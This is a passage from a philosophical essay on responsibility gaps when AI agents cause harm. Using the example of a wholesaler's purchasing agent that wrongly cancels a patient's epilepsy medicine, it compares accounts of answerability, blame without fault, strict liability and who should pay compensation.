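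Goetze could reply that morality sometimes requires us to think of ourselves in a certain way, as it requires parents to think of themselves as parents. The indifferent programmer could not then escape having to answer. But her duty would come from her role rather than from how she sees herself, which brings Goetze's view close to Kiener's. Kiener's causal condition also sets a clearer limit on who must answer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people expected all Muslims to answer for a few extremists. Goetze calls such demands an overreach but does not fully explain why. On Kiener's account, people who had no part in causing the attacks do not meet the condition.

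### If the director says nothing

Suppose the director never contacts the patient. These philosophers would all find her silence troubling, but for different reasons.

| View | What is wrong with her silence | Can the patient demand an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | She lacks a virtue | No, though we would expect her to offer one |
| Enoch | She has not made herself responsible, as she should have | Not until she does so |
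| Kiener (2022) | Perhaps nothing, unless the harm was severe and no one else could come forward | Not until she declares herself answerable |
| Goetze | She has not given the apology and help she already owed | Yes, if the connection is strong enough |
| Kiener (2024) | She has not given the answer she already owed | Yes |

Goetze argues that Enoch's account often contains an unnecessary step, in which people take responsibility by giving themselves a duty. Enoch defends this step with a version of the lorry case in which the child survives. In his view, a driver who never visits the hospital fails to take responsibility, while one who visits once and never returns takes responsibility but does not live up to it. Goetze replies that the driver owed several visits from the start and made either none or only one. This explanation is simpler and fits what people would complain about. The patient,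 for example, would be upset that the director had not explained what happened, not that she had failed to give herself a duty to explain it.

The same objection applies to Kiener's own earlier view. If the director already owed the patient an answer when the seizure happened, declaring herself answerable does not create that obligation. Kiener therefore argues that when many people owe an answer, the declaration instead gives the victim permission to turn to the volunteer, so the choice is no longer arbitrary. The volunteer is like a tenant who offers to deal with the landlord when several tenants owe the rent. Kiener keeps both ideas in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025).

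A declaration could still create a new duty for someone who was involved but does not meet both conditions. Carol's backup system would have failed but was never used, so she did not contribute to the crash, yet she could still make herself answerable for it. Such cases are probably rare, so the power to declare oneself answerable has a much smaller role in the 2024 view than it had in 2022.

Oimann and Tollon (2024) think a key issue in debates about responsibility gaps is which comes first, being responsible or the practice of holding people responsible. If Kiener's 2024 view is correct, the director was answerable all along, and her declaration affects only whom the patient asks. If Enoch is right, she was not responsible until she chose to be.

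### What an answer is worth

Kiener says a director can answer for an agent that nobody fully understands, because answering for it requires her to give her reasons for acting as she did, not a technical account of the agent. She can tell the patient why she let software cancel orders, how she tested it and what she has changed since, even if she can't say why the agent's model classified these two orders as duplicates when it had handled similar ones correctly.

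In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf treats answerability as having two sides, the actor's reasons and how comprehensible they are. An opaque system hardly affects the director's own reasons, but it limits how much of the accident she can make comprehensible. It also weakens any assurance that the accident will not happen again, because she cannot be sure she has removed the cause. She could still forbid the agent to cancel medicines at all, since she does not need to understand its model to do that.

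Whether an answer satisfies victims is partly a question of fact, and Kiener and Goetze rely on examples rather than interviews with victims. A sincere explanation might mean a great deal to the patient. But if a short statement is enough, a firm that often causes harm could have an AI agent write its apologies, and few people would feel that anyone had answered to them. An answer would probably mean more from someone with the authority to change how the firm uses the agent that caused the harm. Goetze stresses that victims often need care and support, which an explanation does not provide. The patient could reasonably want both the director's answer and the money that strict liability would bring.

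Kiener suggests that once people reliably answer for the harm they cause, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless their answers reveal that someone was at fault. He challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say what would still be missing. One possible reply is that some victims want someone to deserve punishment, and an explanation from a blameless director does not satisfy that wish.

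## Whether anyone can deserve blame without fault

The patient could receive full compensation and a frank explanation from the director and still want somebody punished. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), expects machines to leave many people in this position. He calls it a "retribution gap" because people look for someone who deserves punishment and nobody does. Compensation through strict liability or an insurance fund does not close this gap, because it does not make anyone guilty.

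The wish to punish seems to be deep-seated. Danaher cites evidence that every human society has practices of blame and punishment, and that people in experiments punish rule-breakers even when doing so leaves them worse off. The psychologists Carlsmith and Darley found that people, including some who say they favour deterrence, mostly fit the punishment to how bad the act was and how much the person was to blame. Penalties for a company rarely satisfy people. After the 2008 financial crisis, many wanted individual bankers to suffer, not only their banks.

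But this evidence does not support punishing just anyone. If the patient cares whether people deserve their punishment, as most people seem to, they should take no comfort in seeing a director imprisoned who was not at fault.

### Why blame seems to require fault

Kiener wants people to answer for the harm AI does, but denies that anyone can deserve blame for it without being at fault. He argues that blame has to differ from sadness and disappointment. The patient can be sad about the seizure, and disappointed with AI agents in general, without thinking badly of anyone. To blame the director, the patient has to find something wrong with what she did.

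We can test this by asking what she should have done instead. If the patient answers that she should have made the agent phone the clinic, and that is correct, she was at fault. If nobody can name anything she should have done differently, it is hard to see what she would be blamed for.

The case for requiring fault is even stronger for punishment. A tax or a quarantine can burden someone as much as a fine or a short prison sentence. But according to the legal philosopher Antony Duff, a criminal conviction also condemns the defendant for doing wrong without justification or excuse. A court that convicted a faultless director would therefore tell the public something false about her.

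Danaher describes an even stricter standard, under which people deserve punishment only for harm they caused intentionally, recklessly or through gross negligence. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, notes that Danaher is the only one in this debate who thinks ordinary negligence is not enough. The careful director would not deserve punishment under either standard.

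Blame may be worthwhile even when nobody deserves it. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that we have some reason to blame even software, since one valuable function of blame is to change how its target behaves. By the same reasoning, we might blame the director to make other directors careful. But Altehenger and Menges treat whether the software deserves blame as a separate question, and the director, unlike the software, would suffer from being blamed. She has also already taken every reasonable precaution, so blaming her could only teach other directors to use agents less. Making firms pay for accidents would have the same effect without accusing anyone.

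A different defence of faultless blame starts from P. F. Strawson's work. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, explain that on his view our practice of holding people responsible determines who is responsible. A community could then apparently make the director blameworthy by adopting a practice of blaming whoever signs for an agent.

A community's decision to blame someone does not by itself make her blameworthy. If most people began to blame small children, for example, the children would not become blameworthy. Oimann and Tollon say that followers of Strawson usually deal with such cases by adding that the response must be fitting, meaning that there must be the right kind of reason for it. The community would still have to give a reason for resenting a careful director other than its own decision to resent her.

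### Whether a signature can make blame fit

Champagne and Tonkens think that signing a blank check for blame can give others a reason to blame someone who is not at fault. Kiener replies that if the director was not at fault, blame does not fit her and signing cannot change that, and if she was at fault, blame fits her already. He compares signing to announcing that one is worthy of hatred, which does not make hatred fitting.

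Philosophers disagree about what blame is, but Kiener claims that his dilemma holds on all the main theories of blame. Some think that blame is a negative moral judgement about a person or her conduct. On this view, to blame the director, the patient would have to believe that the director acted badly. The director's signature may show that she knew the agent's error rate, but it cannot make the patient's belief true.

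Others think that blame is an emotion, usually resentment or anger. A person lying in hospital may well be angry at the director, and nobody should scold them for it. But an emotion can be understandable without being fitting, like fear of a harmless spider. Resentment is a fitting response to ill will or indifference, and the director showed neither.

On T. M. Scanlon's theory, to blame someone is to see her conduct as having damaged a relationship and to change the relationship accordingly, for example by no longer counting her as a friend. Blame without fault looks most plausible on this theory, because people change their relationships for many reasons. The clinic, for example, might move its orders to another wholesaler after the seizure. Altehenger and Menges accept that blame can be unemotional, as when someone calmly unfriends a person on social media.

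But the clinic might also leave a wholesaler whose warehouse keeps flooding, without blaming it. Leaving is a form of blame only if the clinic thinks the wholesaler treated the patient badly. The signature could matter if the director promised to answer for the agent and then refused to take the patient's calls. The patient would then have good reason to think less of her, but for a new fault that she committed after the seizure.

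Kiener's dilemma therefore seems to show that a declaration alone cannot make someone blameworthy. Defenders of faultless blame have a stronger case when they argue that something else has also changed.

### Strict criminal liability

They could also point to criminal law, which has strict liability too. For some offences, the prosecution has to prove only that the defendant did the forbidden thing. A driver who honestly misread the speedometer, for example, is still guilty of speeding.

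Kiener thinks strict liability offences are no model for war crimes. They are mostly breaches of minor rules that help society run smoothly, and they carry little stigma. The burden also tends to fall on whoever gains most from the activity. A commander whose robots massacre prisoners would face one of the gravest charges, and she uses the robots more to protect her soldiers and serve her country than for her own benefit.

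Convicting a commander who was not at fault would be fairer if she had agreed to this liability beforehand. But Champagne and Tonkens first proposed that she agree once, when she takes command, and she cannot foresee then what the robots will do. After that, she has no more choice than anyone else under strict liability. The army could instead let her accept or refuse liability for each operation. Kiener's second dilemma is that this would be fairer but would leave the responsibility gap open, because nobody would be liable when she refused.

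Champagne and Tonkens answer this well with their rule that the army uses the robots only if someone signs. If the commander refuses, there are no killings to answer for. As long as the army keeps to the rule, it can give her a free choice every time without creating a responsibility gap. But this answer does not help with the first dilemma, because an officer who takes every precaution before signing could still go to prison for a massacre that was not her fault.

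Kiener's objections are weaker for a minor offence that a business commits. The wholesaler, unlike the commander, gains a great deal from its agent. Suppose the law imposed a fixed fine on any wholesaler that cancelled an order for prescription medicine without asking the clinic. The wholesaler would know the rule in advance and could easily obey it, so the fine seems fair. But it would hardly count as blame for the patient's seizure, because it would be the same if the clinic had found some spare tablets and nobody had been ill. Kiener's objections would be stronger against convicting the director of causing a serious injury.

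### Whether using the agent was itself a fault

Everyone knows that AI agents are unpredictable, so perhaps it is negligent or reckless to use one at all. If so, everything the agent did would follow from a human fault, and there would be no gap in responsibility.

Danaher rejects this argument because we do not treat people as reckless for making other useful devices that occasionally cause harm. He also thinks it unfair to blame designers for behaviour they could not reasonably have expected. However, some decisions to hand over a task are clearly wrong, and Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, help explain which.

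Simpson and Müller discuss Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. A child soldier may be too young to be fully responsible for a killing, but this does not excuse Kony. His purposes were evil, but they think a commander with better purposes would not be excused either, because it is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who lacks the competence for it. Handing a learner driver the keys and staying at home is negligent for the same reason.

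They contrast Kony's case with that of the two ten-year-old boys who murdered the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen anything like it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. Both cases involve children, who are hard to predict, but Kony armed children and led them into battle.

Whether the wholesaler's six-month trial justified letting the agent act unsupervised depends on what the trial covered. If the agent spent those months ordering bandages and gloves, the trial showed very little about whether it could safely cancel medicines. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that unpredictability makes the duty of care more demanding, because developers who cannot tell what a system will decide must think harder about what might go wrong. The same presumably applies to deployers.

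Many firms would probably fail this test, so the reply is stronger than Danaher suggests. But suppose the trial included plenty of medicine orders and the agent made fewer mistakes than the human buyers. If using the agent was still reckless, keeping the buyers would have been even more reckless, which few people believe.

### Guarantees, consent and luck

The director could also take on a duty that careful effort alone does not satisfy. Adams (2014) points out that many of our responsibilities are for outcomes. Parents have to see that their children are fed, and a captain has to bring her passengers safely to their destination. Similarly, Adams says that a manufacturer's managers and employees are responsible for the quality of the products as well as for their own efforts. If the director had guaranteed that no patient would miss a dose because of the agent, the seizure would show that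 she had broken her word, and breaking a duty of this kind looks like a fault.

But a duty to bring about an outcome still allows for excuses. Suppose a wave that no forecaster expected sinks the captain's ship. She has not delivered her passengers safely, and she may owe their families a great deal, but nobody should blame her. The director has the same kind of excuse. Her guarantee would still help the patient, who could demand an apology and compensation without having to show what went wrong.

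She might deserve blame for giving the guarantee. If she knew that about one in 25 chains of steps contained a mistake, she should not have promised that the agent would never harm a patient. That would be an ordinary fault, committed when she made the promise, even if no patient ever had a seizure. A promise to answer for the agent's mistakes would have been more honest, and she could still keep it.

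Champagne and Tonkens also compare signing a blank check with consenting to an operation. A patient who consents gives up the right to complain if a known risk occurs, as long as the surgeon met professional standards. Similarly, the director who signs gives up the right to complain about being singled out.

Her consent answers the charge that blaming her would be unfair to her, but it does not show that she deserves blame. A patient who agrees to an operation and loses the feeling in one hand, despite the surgeon's care, may have no complaint against the surgeon, yet did not deserve the loss. Consent removes an objection to imposing a burden, but we still need a reason to impose it. The wholesaler might have a reason to ask the director to resign, because the clinics may trust it more under someone else. The reason for blaming her, however, would have to be that she did wrong, which is false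 even if she agrees to let people say it.

The remaining argument is about luck. Wolf's two drivers both neglected their brakes, but most people blame the one who killed a child more than the one who got home safely. Courts in many countries also punish dangerous driving more severely when someone dies. Philosophers call this moral luck, because the blame people receive depends partly on things they could not control. If bad luck can increase the director's blame, perhaps it can also make the director blameworthy without any fault.

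Both of Wolf's drivers, however, were at fault before luck came into it. Without that fault, they would be like Williams's lorry driver, for whom people feel sorry. Bad luck seems to increase existing blame rather than create it, and many philosophers, including Wolf, deny that it even increases blame. Altehenger and Menges mention Derk Pereboom's more radical view that luck undermines the kind of agency needed to deserve blame at all. If Pereboom is right, we should blame the careless driver less, and we have no reason to start blaming the careful one.

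Suppose a second wholesaler ran the same agent after the same trial, and its agent also cancelled an order for epilepsy medicine, but the clinic had some tablets left. If neither director did anything wrong, it is hard to believe that only one deserves punishment because the other's clinic had spare tablets. If both should have stopped their agents from cancelling medicines, both were at fault, and the seizure only drew attention to one of them.

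### Relying on ordinary negligence

Those who refuse to blame people who are not at fault still have to say what should happen when an agent causes harm. The philosophers Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer would rely on existing standards. Königs reports that they deny that responsibility gaps arise and, like other writers, stress that anyone who uses an autonomous system negligently is to blame for the harm.

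Königs gives the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not control the vehicle or predict exactly what it would do, but she is obviously to blame. She would also be to blame if she knew the risk was high and ignored it, or if she wanted to hurt someone. Königs does not rule out responsibility gaps, but he says they can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. He challenges people who believe in gaps to say what conduct would be blameless with an autonomous machine but blameworthy with an ordinary one.

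The wholesaler's case suggests an answer. Suppose the wholesaler had used a conventional program with a written rule to cancel any order that matched another from the same week. Anyone who read the rule would have seen the danger, so leaving it in place would have been negligent. An agent has no such rule to read, and a careful trial may not reveal how it will treat a clinic with a new patient. The director would have run the same risk with either system, but reasonable care would have uncovered it only in the conventional program. Königs could object that failing to read a rule and failing to discover a hidden tendency are different conduct. If so, a gap is simply the kind of accident people have always had, one that reasonable care could not have prevented.

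Some people worry that firms will become careless if nobody is responsible for what their agents do. Königs replies that firms will have no excuse for carelessness, because a careless firm can still face blame, claims for damages and punishment. This reply is right about care, but blame for carelessness gives a careful firm no reason to hand less work to its agent.

Negligence probably accounts for most of what angers people about AI accidents, but it can be hard to detect. If the wholesaler will not release its test results, the patient cannot tell whether the harm was a real accident or the result of a badly planned trial.

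### Accepting that sometimes nobody is to blame

Königs thinks the remaining gaps are harmless. Champagne, who defended the blank check with Tonkens, replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that this makes no sense, because a responsibility gap that leaves everybody unmoved would be like a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had already allowed for this in a footnote, where he says that if "gap" implies a problem, he would say there are no gaps. This part of their dispute is about the word "gap", and it doesn't settle whether the patient has lost anything important if no one is to blame.

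Sparrow held that in war, respect for enemies requires someone to be responsible for their deaths. Königs answers that a government could show respect by putting up a monument, or commanders could observe a minute's silence. These seem poor substitutes for a grieving family. His better point is that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might sometimes require autonomous weapons. Similarly, our patient would probably have preferred a smaller chance of a seizure to a better chance of finding someone to blame.

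Gogoshin observes that nearly everyone in this debate, whether or not they think responsibility gaps exist, assumes that a meaningful life and a working society depend on moral responsibility. Gogoshin doubts that AI threatens any part of our responsibility practices that we ought to care about. But even someone who shares this doubt needs to know how much harm is acceptable when no one is to blame.

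Simpson and Müller answer this with the idea of a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that a system ought to have. Suppose engineers design a bridge for vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineers put too much sand in the concrete, the engineers are to blame. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, since the money needed to withstand such floods could have done more good elsewhere.

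With some products, a single failure is not enough to show that the product is too dangerous. Mefloquine, a drug against malaria, can cause hallucinations. If the acceptable rate were one patient in 1,000, we would need to know how many others had taken the drug before we could say whether one man's hallucinations showed that it was too dangerous. Simpson and Müller think the manufacturer might owe him compensation even if it was right to sell the drug. Similarly, one wrong cancellation by an AI agent does not show that it was wrong to use the agent.

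Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who bears it as well as on the total expected harm. Simpson and Müller show this with figures partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each have a one in 500,000 chance of dying, so we expect 40 deaths.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
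| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Quarter everyone's risk | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Shifting risk onto a minority saves more lives than halving everyone's risk, but it exposes a million people to five times the risk they faced before. Fully protecting half the people is also unequal, but it makes everybody safer. Quartering everyone's risk instead would be fairer, if it were possible.

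Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the policy that completely protects half the people. An army that sends robots removes the danger to its own soldiers, and civilians on the other side also become safer if the robots make fewer mistakes than soldiers would. They require that the robots pose less risk to those civilians than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. Some civilians would still die, and nobody would be to blame for some of those deaths.

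These conditions are a useful test for the wholesaler. Its agent might cancel fewer necessary orders than human buyers did but still put newly diagnosed patients at greater risk, because a clinic's order for a new patient can look like a duplicate. The wholesaler would then have lowered its overall error rate but shifted risk onto a minority of patients. A trial that measured only the overall rate would not have revealed this.

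The agent may also fail the second condition, because the wholesaler could have lowered the risk by having someone phone the clinic before every cancellation of a medicine. Simpson and Müller count anything short of what is feasible as a failure to take reasonable precautions. That standard is stricter than ordinary negligence. It seems about right for epilepsy medicine, though it is probably too strict for an agent that orders paper clips. Under it, the wholesaler would be blameworthy after all, but for omitting the phone call, not because anyone had signed a declaration.

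Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps in choices where two moral obligations conflict and neither outweighs the other, as when a doctor has time to save only one of two patients. Whatever she does, she leaves undone something she ought to have done. She may suffer for it, and others may blame her unfairly. She could pass the decision to someone else, but that person would then suffer instead, whereas a machine would not. Danaher thinks it can be right to let a reliable machine decide and to accept that nobody is responsible for its choice.

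The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision keep full responsibility for it. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating a choice can be blameless even when making it oneself would not be. He adds that people who face a tragic choice often should not bear the blame for it. The last point seems right, but then the managers would be blameless even without the machine, so the machine has not created a responsibility gap.

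Danaher's argument also applies only to tragic choices. Cancelling what looks like a duplicate order is not a tragic choice, because nobody has to suffer if the wholesaler gets it right. It would be different in a shortage, with enough medicine for only one of two clinics. Even then, the director would have to defend the priorities she gave the agent. Otherwise firms could avoid blame for unpopular decisions by having software make them, a danger Danaher's critics have pointed out.

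### Refusing to use agents

Anyone who finds blameless harm intolerable can decline to use the machines that cause it, as Sparrow recommends for weapons. This is more realistic than it may sound. Simpson and Müller, who disagree with Sparrow, point out that many countries gave up anti-personnel landmines under the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. They add that it is easier to give up a technology before people have come to rely on it.

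However, without the agent, the wholesaler would need human buyers, who would also cancel some orders wrongly, sometimes through no fault of their own. More of their mistakes might come from carelessness, which would give injured patients more people to blame, but that is hardly a reason to prefer them. If the agent is safer for every group of patients, refusing to use it would mean accepting more injuries so that more people could be blamed. It makes more sense to withhold only particular tasks from the agent. The wholesaler could let it buy and renegotiate freely but never cancel a medicine, and would lose very little by doing so.

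### Scapegoats

All these proposals leave some victims with nobody to punish, and Danaher fears that people will then punish the wrong person. Courts might stretch the law on gross negligence or command responsibility to cover a careful manufacturer. When a large team has built a machine, each member may deserve only a tiny share of the blame or none, but people may be tempted to put all the blame on one of them.

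People might also blame the machine, as a hotel owner does in the British comedy *Fawlty Towers* when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. Danaher worries that companies could exploit this habit by making robots look human, so that customers get angry with the robot and forget who made it. An AI agent that apologises in the first person might have the same effect.

Danaher also sees a danger to the legal system. If people repeatedly see serious harm go unpunished, they may lose respect for the courts or take revenge. The danger depends on whether people's sense of justice can change. Some scholars think that people everywhere share similar intuitions about punishment, while others think that these intuitions vary between cultures and can shift. If they can shift, Danaher suggests, accidents without culprits may give those who care more about preventing harm than about retribution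 a chance to win support. Königs does not think the law should cater to retributive desires at all, but he expects that punishing people who were careless might partly satisfy those desires.

At the wholesaler, the engineers' findings would clear the supervisor, but probably only if the firm publishes them before people have made up their minds. The director might protect her sooner by signing a promise to take the blame for whatever harm the agent causes. But if the director was just as careful as she was, the director would only be a willing scapegoat.

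## Whether it is fair to make a faultless deployer pay

Even when nobody deserves blame for an accident, someone has to pay for it. If the wholesaler doesn't pay for the patient's care, the patient, her family or the taxpayer will have to, and none of them was at fault either. Strict liability may give firms the right incentives, but a careful firm could still complain that the bill is unfair.

People often pay for damage that wasn't their fault without feeling wronged. In *Outcome Responsibility*, Zellentin (2018) describes someone who lights a bonfire in the garden with all the usual precautions, but a gust of wind sends sparks into the neighbour's shed. He apologises and pays, though nobody thinks badly of him. Zellentin finds it fairer for the person who caused the damage to pay than for the victim to pay, and she sees no other option. A public fund could also pay, but then the cost would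 fall on other blameless people.

Some philosophers think a duty to pay without fault makes no moral sense. Gardner describes their view as the belief that blameless actions cannot worsen a person's moral situation, and quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that strict liability "seems irrational as a moral position". Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, replies that when we hold a firm negligent we criticise how it behaved, whereas when we hold it strictly liable we criticise only its failure to repair the harm. On this view, the wholesaler did nothing wrong by running the agent, but it would wrong the patient by failing to compensate her. We still need a reason why the deployer in particular should pay.

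### Three careful deployers

The wholesaler is a fairly easy case, so it helps to compare it with two others. One is a large AI company that runs an online pharmacy with an agent it built. The other is a sole trader who supplies medicines to a few care homes. The manufacturers he buys from now take orders only from agents, so he had to buy one or close his business.

Suppose all three took every reasonable precaution, and that each agent causes one serious injury per million orders, at a cost of $1 million.

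| Deployer | Orders a year | Serious injuries to expect | Average cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | 10 million | Ten a year | $10 million |
| Wholesaler | 200,000 | One every five years | $200,000 |
| Sole trader | 2,000 | One every 500 years | $2,000 |

Every order causes patients an average of $1 of harm, whoever runs the agent. The AI company can predict its bill fairly well, but the sole trader has about a 6% chance of injuring anyone in a thirty-year career, and would then owe $1 million.

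### Taking the bad results with the good

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued in 1988 that people should bear the bad results of what they do because they take the credit for the good ones. A shopkeeper, for example, keeps her profit even if some of it was luck. In *Responsibility and Fault* (2002), Honoré calls this "outcome responsibility". Acting involves taking certain risks, so people can be responsible for results that were bad luck. Whether they also deserve blame or legally owe money is a separate question.

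This arrangement is fair only if the same rules apply to everyone, whoever takes the gains also takes the losses, and people come out ahead over time. Zellentin adds that if we defend such a rule by its usefulness, people must know about it before they act. We can't charge them afterwards on the ground that the rule would have been a good one.

The AI company meets these conditions easily, since it profits from millions of orders and pays for ten injuries. The wholesaler also keeps the money its agent saves every week. The sole trader keeps his profits too, but one accident could cost him more than he earns in his lifetime.

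The political philosopher David Miller, who developed Honoré's idea, imagines an unusually clumsy person who breaks something in a shop full of cut glass. She can't help being clumsy, but Miller holds her responsible because she knew about it and could have stayed out of the shop. Similarly, the wholesaler could have avoided using an AI agent by keeping its human buyers, but the sole trader needed one to stay in business.

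The weak point in Honoré's argument is that firms don't collect all the good results of what they do. If its agent's fast delivery of a medicine saves a life, the wholesaler still receives only the price of the medicine, so it could object to paying the full cost of an injury. One possible answer is that the person it saved owes it thanks but had no right to the faster delivery, whereas the injured patient had a right not to be harmed. That answer is plausible, but it relies on the patient's rights rather than on Honoré's symmetry between good luck and bad.

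### Risks that run only one way

*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) puts the victim's rights first and decides who should pay by comparing the risks that people impose on each other. A pilot endangers the people whose houses she flies over, but they do not endanger her. If she crashes into one of the houses, she should pay even if she flew carefully. Two pilots flying near each other create equal risks, so if they collide, a pilot should have to pay only if she flew carelessly.

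Under Fletcher's principle, everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Compensation makes up for the loss when someone imposes more than a fair share of risk on others, even for a good reason. In a Minnesota case from 1910, a ship's captain kept his vessel tied to another man's dock through a two-day storm. The court agreed that putting to sea would have been foolish, but still awarded the dock's owner $500 for the damage.

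The patient imposes no comparable risk on any of our three deployers, so on Fletcher's view she has a right to compensation whichever of them injured her. But if the wholesaler's agent and a supplier's agent sometimes cancel each other's orders by mistake, the risks are roughly equal and each firm should bear its own losses. As agents spread, more of the harm between businesses will be of this kind, but patients, like the people under the flight path, will still face risks they don't impose in return.

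However, Fletcher separates the victim's right to compensation from the defendant's duty to pay it. A defendant who created a one-sided risk may be excused if he acted under compulsion or could not have known of the danger. In one case, a cab driver jumped out of his moving cab to escape a gunman. This put pedestrians at serious risk, but the court excused him because nobody could fairly have expected him to stay.

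The excuse of ignorance would not help the wholesaler, because anyone can foresee that a patient may suffer if software cancels her medicine. It might help a deployer whose agent did a kind of harm that nobody had imagined. Fletcher mentions a company whose blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. A Utah court did not make the company pay, because the company could not have anticipated this. If courts were as lenient with deployers of AI agents, victims of the strangest failures would get nothing, and those failures are the most likely to leave a responsibility gap.

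The sole trader could plead compulsion, but his case is weaker than the cab driver's, because losing a business is less frightening than facing a gun and he had time to think. Even if we excuse him, the patient keeps her right to compensation. Fletcher suggests that victims like her might have a priority claim on a social insurance scheme, which seems better than ruining the trader or leaving the patient uncompensated.

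Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects Fletcher's principle because he thinks two considerations override it, how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. Suppose a volunteer pilot drops medicines to a remote village that asked for them, and a parcel goes through a roof. The villagers imposed no risk on her, but it seems harsh to make her pay when she flew entirely for their benefit. One-sided risk seems to matter, but probably less than Fletcher thought.

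### Paying for what one gains from

Keating argues that when an activity benefits some people more than others, the costs of accidents should fall on people in proportion to what they gain. When an activity benefits and burdens everyone equally, as driving roughly does, people can fairly bear their own losses. Judges have long appealed to this kind of fairness, as Keating notes in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, although most scholars of the subject have preferred economic arguments.

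The wholesaler might object that clinics and patients also benefit from its agent, through cheaper medicine. Keating replies that the firm can pass the cost on to them in its prices. An injured patient may have benefited a little too, but nowhere near enough to make up for a lasting injury.

Another objection is that every accident arises from the interaction of two activities. The clinic sent two identical orders in a week, so perhaps the seizure should be attributed to running a clinic. Some legal theorists conclude that we can't assign an accident to one activity without deciding who was at fault. Keating points out that courts regularly do, for example when they decide whether an injury happened in the course of someone's employment. They have to judge what is typical of an activity, but not who was at fault. Mistaking a real order for a duplicate is a typical error for a purchasing agent,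 so the seizure should be attributed to the agent's work.

Keating's argument depends on the activity being large. A company that fills enough pressurised bottles can be sure some will burst and add the expected cost to the price of a drink. The AI company can likewise add $1 to every order. But when the activity is small, strict liability only moves a ruinous loss from one unlucky person to another. Keating thinks negligence is better in such cases, because it is cheaper to run and no less fair.

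The sole trader by himself belongs in this second group. But Keating accepts that contracts can make small firms part of a larger enterprise, as when small hauliers carry petrol for refineries and filling stations. The trader's agent links him to its developer and to the manufacturers that insist on agents. Together they are large enough to spread the cost, and they all gain from the arrangement.

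### Having a real choice

H. L. A. Hart argued that the law should punish people only if they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. Compensation is less serious than punishment, but similar reasoning applies. A firm has less to complain about if it knew the rule and could have avoided the cost. In *Moral Responsibility Scepticism*, Shaw describes a widespread intuition that fits this view, that people may fairly bear the foreseeable results of their own choices and should not expect others to pay for them.

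T. M. Scanlon's account gives more weight to the quality of the options. He holds that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on what they choose, but that choice has this value only when they have decent alternatives and enough information. In his best-known example, a city has to move hazardous waste. Officials fence off the site and warn everyone, but one resident goes to look anyway and breathes in the dust. He has no complaint against the city if it gave him a good enough chance to stay safe, but he would have had one if the only road to his house had run past the site.

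The AI company chose how to build its agent and what to use it for. The wholesaler could have kept its human buyers or stopped the agent from cancelling medicines. The sole trader has little real choice about using an agent, although he may have smaller choices, such as whether to confirm each cancellation himself. It would be fair to charge him for making those choices badly. It could also be fair to make him pay a modest insurance premium, because people need less choice about small burdens than about large ones.

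The patient had no choice in any of the three cases. When neither the victim nor the deployer had much choice, we should consider whether someone else should pay. Tadros (2020) argues in *Distributing responsibility* that social structures, and the choices people make within them, affect who will be responsible for what. The sole trader became a deployer because the manufacturers stopped taking orders from people, so the manufacturers could fairly bear some of the cost.

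Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, combines choice and gain. When no one seems responsible for a bad outcome, Gong assigns responsibility mainly to people who

- intentionally and voluntarily used their earlier control in a way that left the later situation uncontrolled, and
- expected to benefit personally from doing so.

The AI company and the wholesaler clearly fit this description. The sole trader expected to benefit but hardly gave up control voluntarily. Gong thinks that, in theory, every responsibility gap includes at least one person who meets both conditions. That seems too optimistic, because a charity's staff might hand a helpline to an agent purely for the callers' sake, without anyone expecting a personal benefit. The proposal is much more convincing as a guide to who should pay than as a way to settle who deserves blame, where it would also face the objections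 to blaming careful people.

### Where the arguments agree and disagree

| Reason for charging the deployer | AI company | Wholesaler | Sole trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes the credit for good results (Honoré) | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as one loss could outweigh all his gains |
| It imposes a one-sided risk (Fletcher) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless compulsion excuses him |
| It gains from the risk and can spread the cost (Keating) | Yes | Yes, if it insures | Only as part of a larger enterprise |
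| It had a real choice (Hart and Scanlon) | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| It gave up control voluntarily, expecting to gain (Gong) | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The wholesaler therefore has a weak complaint. These arguments rely on different facts about it, so if it rejected any one of them, it would still have to answer the others. The AI company's complaint is even weaker, because the company also designed the agent.

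The arguments differ most on deployers who gain little. Fletcher would make the charity pay if a caller came to harm, because the callers impose no risk on the charity. Under Gong's conditions, the charity would not have to pay. On Keating's view, those who benefit should pay, mainly the callers, and a small charge on each call might be the fairest way to collect the money. But if the callers are too poor to pay, that is a good reason for donors or the state to pay instead.

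### When a contract moves the cost

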